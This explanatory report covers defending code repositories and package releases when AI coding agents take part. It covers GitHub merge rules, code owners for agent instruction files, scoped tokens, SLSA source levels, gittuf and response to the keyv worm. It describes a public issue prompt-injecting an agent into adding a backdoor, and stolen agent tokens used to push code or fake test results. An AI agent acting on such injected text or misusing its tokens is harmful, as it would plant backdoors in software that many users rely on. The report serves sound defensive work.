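OpenSourceMalware expects the scanner to catch known malware and obvious credential theft, but to miss packages that download their harmful code later or wait before they act. The keyv worm published its packages a week after the announcement. The scanner either wasn't fully running yet or missed them, and GitHub hadn't given a start date that would show which.

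### The cost of late security fixes

Any measure that delays malicious releases can also delay legitimate ones, including security fixes. When a package's developers fix a flaw and publish the details, attackers learn about it too, and projects that haven't updated remain exposed.

Most projects already take far longer than any waiting period to deal with flaws in their dependencies. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured this delay in projects that use Maven, the main package system for Java. In 445 cases, the first pull request or issue about a flaw came a median of 105 days after the US National Vulnerability Database published it, and the project then committed the fix within a day. In another 242 cases, the first pull request or issue came after a median of 57.5 days, and the fix took another six.

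Three more days would matter little to a project that takes three months, but they would be a substantial delay in the roughly one-fifth of these 687 cases where the pull request or issue came within a week of publication.

Dependabot avoids most of this conflict by exempting security updates from the waiting period. GitHub's *Tame Dependabot* (2024) explains that the exemption works only if the project has turned on Dependabot's security updates, which require two other settings. A project with only ordinary version updates turned on gets its security fixes three days late.

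The exemption also can't apply to a flaw that hasn't been announced. Developers often release a fix before they publish the details, so an ordinary update can protect a project before attackers know where to look. The Maven study found that projects with ordinary version updates turned on had the shortest median delay, and the waiting period slows those updates. But projects often don't use this head start. The study examined 31 cases in which a pull request or issue came before the announcement and the fix came after it. In nine of them, Dependabot had proposed the update, and the project didn't merge it until the flaw was public.

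## Merge rules and credentials that limit the damage

A project can limit the harm from a takeover by ensuring that no single compromised agent, account or token can write, approve and release a change. GitHub's merge rules, the conditions a change must meet before it enters a protected branch, mostly separate writing from approving. But an administrator can switch these rules off, so a release needs separate approval.

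### Who can approve a change

The basic rule requires a pull request and at least one approval from someone with write access for every change to the default branch. Without it, anyone who can push to that branch can skip review. According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, public projects can set such rules on the free plan.

GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests. If an agent works under a developer's account, the developer counts as the author and someone else has to approve. If the agent has its own account, this rule doesn't cover the person who gave it the task, because that person isn't formally the author. If they could approve the result, an attacker could use one stolen account both to have the agent write the code and to approve it.

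GitHub closes this gap for Copilot's cloud agent by not counting the requester's approval. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* says that the requester can't approve the pull request at all. Either way, the protection works only if the project requires approvals, since otherwise the requester can merge the change without one.

GitHub documents this rule only for Copilot. If a project's agent uses another identity, such as the Claude GitHub App, the maintainers should agree that whoever asks the agent for a change will let someone else approve it.

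If a project counts approvals from Copilot's code reviewer toward its required approvals, administrators can limit them to certain files, such as documentation, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). Without that limit, if a project requires only one approval, Copilot's agent could write a change and Copilot's reviewer could approve it without a person's approval. AI review is safer as an extra check than as a replacement for a person's approval.

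### Changes after approval

If a reviewer approves the date library's 29 February fix and a compromised agent then pushes another commit to the same pull request, the old approval still counts unless a rule requires a new one. *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, guidance from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), warns of attackers who add dangerous code just before a merge.

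GitHub offers two settings that protect against someone hijacking an approved pull request. The first cancels existing approvals whenever the proposed changes differ from what the reviewer saw. The second keeps old approvals but requires someone other than the last person who pushed to approve the newest version. If a project requires two approvals, only one of them has to be for the newest version under the second setting. GitHub recommends the first setting for projects worried about hijacking.

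An attacker may also be able to unblock a merge by dismissing a review. When a reviewer has requested changes and isn't available, anyone with write access can normally dismiss that review. Since July 2026, administrators have been able to choose who may dismiss reviews as part of the same ruleset (GitHub, *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets*, 2026).

Required tests have a similar weakness. By default, any person or program with write permission can set the result of any check, so a compromised agent with a suitable token could mark its own tests as passed. Administrators can prevent this by accepting each result only from the app that is supposed to run the test.

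When a branch requires signed commits, GitHub still accepts "Partially verified" ones, so a signed commit can enter the branch even if it names somebody other than the signer as its author. The requirement also makes merging less convenient, because only a pull request's author can combine its commits into one on GitHub's website.

### Owners for sensitive files

A code owner is a person or team who must approve changes to certain files. Maintainers list the owners in a file called CODEOWNERS and turn on a rule that requires their approval. If a file has several owners, any one of them can approve.

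Workflow files need owners because they can publish packages. Settings files that start programs in Claude Code, Cursor or VS Code need owners too, as do instruction files, which are easier to forget. According to GitHub, Copilot's reviewer reads AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, GEMINI.md and REVIEW.md as well as its own instructions. The CODEOWNERS file also needs an owner, or an attacker could remove a file's owner from it in one pull request and change that file in the next.

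A code-owner rule protects only the branches it covers, and only when changes are merged. The attacker who published malicious SAP packages only had to change a workflow on a side branch, and the keyv worm's settings files could run from any infected branch that a developer opened. A changed instruction file can also influence Copilot's review before the file's code owner has seen the change.

GitHub can reject any push that changes chosen files, on every branch, but only in private and internal repositories on paid plans. A public project can instead give the agent a token without the separate permission that GitHub requires for changing workflow files. This protects the workflows but not the agents' settings files.

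Version tags need rules too, and a ruleset can forbid moving or deleting them. A tag is a name such as v2.1 that points to a particular commit, and other projects often download code by its tag. In March 2025, an attacker used a leaked token from a bot account to move almost every tag of tj-actions/changed-files, a workflow step used in about 23,000 repositories, to a malicious commit. *gittuf a signed log for git refs* (2026) points out that signing a tag doesn't prevent this, because the attacker changes where the name points and leaves the signed contents alone.

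### Consent before workflows run

By default, workflows don't run on Copilot's changes until someone approves the run. This protects the project's tokens only if someone reads the changes before approving. GitHub advises paying particular attention to changes in the folder that contains the workflow files.

The wait also slows the agent down, because the tests don't run until someone approves them. A team that requests dozens of changes a day may want to turn the wait off. Doing so is less risky if the tests run with a read-only token and no secrets. The wait doesn't apply to an agent that pushes under a developer's account, because GitHub attributes its pushes to the developer.

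### Administrators and other exceptions

Each ruleset can have a list of people, teams and apps that may bypass it. An agent on that list can ignore the rules, and so can anyone who steals its token. The same is true of an administrator, who is a more valuable target.

Even if the list is empty, an administrator can still edit the ruleset. *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security* (Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker with one privileged account could turn a rule off, push a change and turn the rule on again. According to the paper, hosting services had no setting to require a second administrator's agreement for this.

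In June 2018, someone took over the GitHub organization of Gentoo, a Linux distribution, after an administrator had reused a leaked password. The attacker removed Gentoo's developers from the organization and pushed destructive code, which stayed in place for eight to ten hours. Merge rules would not have helped, because the attacker had the administrator role and could change them.

A project can limit administrator permissions to as few people as possible and withhold them from agents and everyday tokens. Large organizations can stream GitHub's audit log, which records rule changes, to their own system, and GitHub advises against enabling agents without doing so. An organization can use the log to detect that someone switched a rule off for two minutes, but not to prevent it.

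### Credentials that are worth less to a thief

The way a project issues credentials determines how much an attacker gains from stealing one.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A separate identity for each agent | Confusion between the agent's work and a developer's, and having to lock out the developer to stop the agent | Harmful commits that the real agent makes after a stranger misleads it |
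| Tokens that expire quickly and cover one repository | Later use of a token from an old log, and access to other projects | Immediate use by a program on the same machine |
| A signing key that needs a physical touch | Copying the key, and signing without anyone noticing | A touch from someone who hasn't checked the commit |
| No release secrets where agents work | Theft of a publishing token | Publication through a workflow that the agent can change |

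Giving an agent its own account helps only if the agent can't also use the developer's login. An agent running on the developer's laptop may still find the developer's token in a settings file. Running the agent on another machine more reliably keeps it away from those credentials.

Short-lived tokens can still be stolen. The keyv worm could extract temporary credentials from the memory of a machine running a GitHub workflow, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Limiting a token to one repository still helps, because the thief can't use it anywhere else. A rule under consideration for a future version of SLSA, the supply-chain standard, would forbid tokens that work for whoever holds them.

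With touch-protected signing, a developer keeps the private key on a small hardware device. The computer sends the device the data to sign, and the device signs only after someone touches it. Malware on the computer can't copy the key or sign commits when nobody is there to touch the device. It can still request a signature when the developer expects to give one, and most devices have no screen to show what they are signing.

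This protection weakens if a coding agent makes dozens of commits a day with the developer's key, because the developer will get used to touching the device without looking. If the agent has its own key, the developer can reserve the touch for commits they have read. The touch requirement also doesn't apply to GitHub's platform signatures.

### SLSA's levels for source code

A user who installs the date library can't see whether its merge rules were on when a particular change went in. SLSA version 1.2, released in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025), addresses this with four levels for source code, which are defined in SLSA's *Source*.

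| Source level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | The project keeps its code in a version control system |
| 2 | Nobody can rewrite the branch's history, and the hosting system records who made each change, when, and under which rules |
| 3 | The hosting system enforces the project's own rules continuously and records that it did |
| 4 | Two trusted people agree to the final version of every change |

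The hosting system issues these records as attestations when the branch changes. If an administrator turns a rule off and someone merges a change while it is off, the project can no longer claim unbroken enforcement and has to restart that claim from a later commit. Turning a rule off for two minutes to merge a change would therefore leave a trace that users can check.

At level 4, a trusted person has to be a human whom the project has authorized to propose and approve changes. This excludes AI reviewers and the agent that wrote the code. If an agent or a stranger submits the change, two trusted people have to review it.

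The standard allows an exception to its review requirement for a "trusted robot", a program whose identity and code no single person can influence, and gives Dependabot as an example. If a coding agent reads public issues, a stranger can post one that changes what the agent writes without changing its program. The definition covers only the program, so a project could exempt such an agent from review and apparently still claim level 4. A user who relies on the level would need to check which robots the project has exempted.

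The hosting system also normally issues these records, so an attacker who controlled it could issue false ones. Few projects seem to use them so far. In July 2026, ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed SLSA's own tool for the source levels as a proof of concept with 18 stars.

### Checking approvals without trusting the host

gittuf, an open-source tool by Yelgundhalli and colleagues, moves the rules and the record of approvals from the hosting service into the repository, where everyone has a copy. For the date library, it would work like this:

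1. The maintainers sign a policy, for example that a change to the default branch needs signatures from two of three listed keys.
2. Whenever someone moves the branch to a new commit, their software adds a signed entry to a log. The entry names the branch, the new commit and the previous entry.
3. Reviewers sign their approvals, and gittuf stores these alongside the log.
4. Anyone with a copy can check each entry against the policy that applied at the time.

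A stolen GitHub token isn't enough to produce a valid entry, because the thief also needs the signing keys. The policy can require several signatures for changes to itself, which closes the administrator gap in GitHub's rules. A maintainer can also use one key for writing code and keep another offline for changing the policy. According to gittuf's design document, agents and other bots have their own keys, and the check doesn't use the names typed on commits.

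The designers examined published accounts of seven past attacks on source code, including the Gentoo takeover and two malicious commits to the programming language PHP in 2021. They concluded that gittuf, their own tool, would have protected against all seven, but they did not test this by replaying the attacks.

In tests on the repositories of Git and Kubernetes (a large system for running programs on many machines), gittuf increased storage by 0.7 to 3.6 percent. Checking 1,000 pushes to Kubernetes took 22 seconds with a rule for the main branch, and almost seven minutes with 30 additional rules covering nearly 12,000 files. Developers normally check only the few pushes since their last update, so they would rarely notice the delay.

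gittuf mainly detects violations, since GitHub will still accept a push that breaks the policy. One honest developer running the check is enough to discover it, but that might happen after the malicious package is out. To prevent a release, something has to run the check before publication, in a place where the attacker can't delete the step.

The tool also depends on everyone using it, because a developer who pushes with ordinary Git adds no entry to the log. GitHub's merge button is also a problem, because GitHub has no key in the project's policy. gittuf's own GitHub app can record approvals, but *gittuf a signed log for git refs* argues that hosting services need to build in the system and sign entries themselves.

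Adoption of gittuf is still limited. It reached beta and moved up to OpenSSF's second tier of projects in June 2025, according to OpenSSF's *From Sandbox to Incubating* (2025). It protects its own repository and some other open-source projects. The financial data company Bloomberg has been testing it, and *SourceFabric* (Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues, 2026) still describes this as a pilot. The paper adds a way for thousands of repositories to share policies, which a company of Bloomberg's size would need.

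### Two maintainers and one agent

Suppose Ana and Ben maintain the date library and give some of the work to Copilot's cloud agent. They adopt these rules:

- Every change to the default branch needs a pull request and one approval from a code owner. Ana and Ben own every file.
- A new commit cancels earlier approvals, and nobody is on the bypass list.
- Workflows on the agent's changes wait for one of them to approve.
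- Ana and Ben sign commits and log in with hardware keys, which they don't leave in their laptops.
- The project has no publishing token. npm holds each new version until one of them approves it with a hardware key.

A stranger's issue misleads the agent into adding a backdoor alongside the 29 February fix. Ana requested the work, so Ben has to approve it. The rules prevent the agent from acting alone, but they can't improve Ben's review. If he misses the backdoor, the approval on npm probably won't stop the attack either.

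Next, an attacker copies the agent's token during a session and can push to the agent's branch until the token expires. Ben has already approved the pull request from that branch, but the attacker's new commit cancels his approval, so he has to review the pull request again. The attacker can't use the token to push to the default branch or approve the release.

Finally, a thief takes Ana's laptop while she is logged in to GitHub. A pull request from Ana's account would need Ben's approval. But the thief can open one from a throwaway account, approve it as Ana and merge it, because the merge rule requires only one owner's approval. If Ana is an administrator, the thief may not need the second account.

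Requiring two approvals would block the throwaway account, but it would also block Ana and Ben. Neither can approve their own pull request, so each would have only one possible approver. Counting Copilot's approval as the second would let them work again, but a thief with Ana's account would then need only Copilot's approval to merge a change. SLSA's level 4 rule fits better because it would let Ben alone approve Ana's change but require both of them to review a stranger's. GitHub's count of approvals can't make that distinction, but gittuf can require signatures from both maintainers' keys.

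The thief still can't publish to npm without Ana's hardware key, as long as changing the npm settings also requires it. Ben may notice a version in the queue that neither he nor Ana started. But if Ana left the key plugged in, the thief may have everything needed for a release. npm's approval step doesn't protect people who install the library directly from GitHub.

| What the attacker controls | Write harmful code | Merge it | Release it |
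|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, through a misleading issue | Yes | Only if Ben approves | Only if a maintainer approves |
| The agent's token | Yes, on one branch | Only if Ben approves | Only if a maintainer approves |
| Ana's laptop, without her hardware key | Yes | Yes | No |

### Projects with one maintainer

A maintainer working alone can't meet a two-person rule. If a GitHub project requires one approval, the maintainer can't approve their own changes, and their approval doesn't count for work they requested from Copilot. They can merge changes only by making an exception to the rule, which an attacker with the maintainer's account could also use.

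Such a project can require pull requests with zero approvals. This keeps tests and a visible record, and prevents an agent from pushing directly to the default branch. The project can reach SLSA's third source level but not the fourth.

The maintainer can still require two separate credentials, even though both belong to the same person. The agent works on a cloud machine with its own identity, and publishing needs a hardware key or phone that the agent can't reach. Someone who steals only the laptop or only the agent's token then can't complete a release. Gridinsoft's *Keyv npm Worm Poisoned 444 Packages* (2026) lists npm's staged publishing, the approval step that Ana and Ben use, as one way to reduce exposure.

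Waiting until the next day to approve a release also helps, because a maintainer who then reads the full list of changes may notice a commit they don't remember. An AI reviewer can add another check, but its review can't establish whether the maintainer wanted the change.

For a sole maintainer, the closest substitute for a two-person rule is to invite a reviewer from another project, but this adds security risks. GitHub counts approvals only from accounts with write access, so the reviewer's account becomes another one that an attacker can steal. The reviewer may also be the attacker, as happened with xz Utils. The maintainer can reduce this risk by choosing someone with a long public record elsewhere and by keeping the right to publish.

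### Responding to a suspected compromise

Developers usually revoke a stolen token as soon as they learn of the theft. After the keyv attack, Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, recommended a different order:

1. **Isolate.** Disconnect affected machines from the network but leave them running, because their memory may contain evidence. Stop the agent's sessions and pause releases.
2. **Preserve evidence.** Copy the malicious files, the workflow logs, the agent's session logs and the text it had read.
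3. **Remove persistence.** Delete the programs and settings files that would start the malware again. Rebuild workflow machines and any computer that definitely ran it.
4. **Revoke.** Start with npm tokens, which the worm used to spread, then cancel the GitHub, cloud and other credentials that the machine could reach.
5. **Audit.** Look for everything the attacker did with those credentials.

The order matters because the keyv worm could leave behind a program that ran an attacker's command once GitHub rejected the stolen token. The attacker could change that command remotely. A disconnected machine gets no reply from GitHub, so the command doesn't run. The malware also can't send out more data. The program deleted itself after 24 hours, so responders need to copy the evidence early.

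Marinho writes that nobody could tell from public analysis what the command would do. In the TanStack attack in May, a similar program deleted the user's entire home folder when the token stopped working, according to Security Boulevard's *The TanStack npm supply chain attack that hit 170 packages* (2026). CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages* (2026), a government advisory, lists rebuilding machines before replacing credentials but doesn't mention the program.

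Delaying revocation is also risky, because the attacker can keep using the stolen token from another computer. Once every infected machine is offline, revoking the token shouldn't trigger the command, so a team could revoke it before it has finished cleaning, as long as the machines stay offline until then. A team that doesn't know how many machines are infected has a harder choice between leaving the attacker with a working token and revoking it at the risk of losing files.

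A misled agent is simpler to deal with if nobody has stolen a token or run malware. The team can suspend the agent's access immediately. The team then needs to delete the misleading text and check everything the agent produced after first reading that text.

The audit has to include commits marked Verified, since GitHub keeps that label even after a developer revokes the signing key. Starting from the earliest possible date of the theft, investigators should also check side branches, tags, workflow files, changes to the merge rules, new keys on the affected accounts and packages published under the project's name.

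Other projects that installed a malicious package also have to clean up. Cycode warned them not to update to the latest version, because for some packages that version was still malicious. Gridinsoft notes that lock files and caches can also bring back a version that npm has already removed.

Removing only the malicious commit may not be enough, because later changes can depend on it. For this reason, Yelgundhalli and colleagues designed gittuf's recovery procedure to restore the files from before the first violation and cancel every later change to that branch, including those that followed the rules. Developers then add the legitimate changes back one by one.
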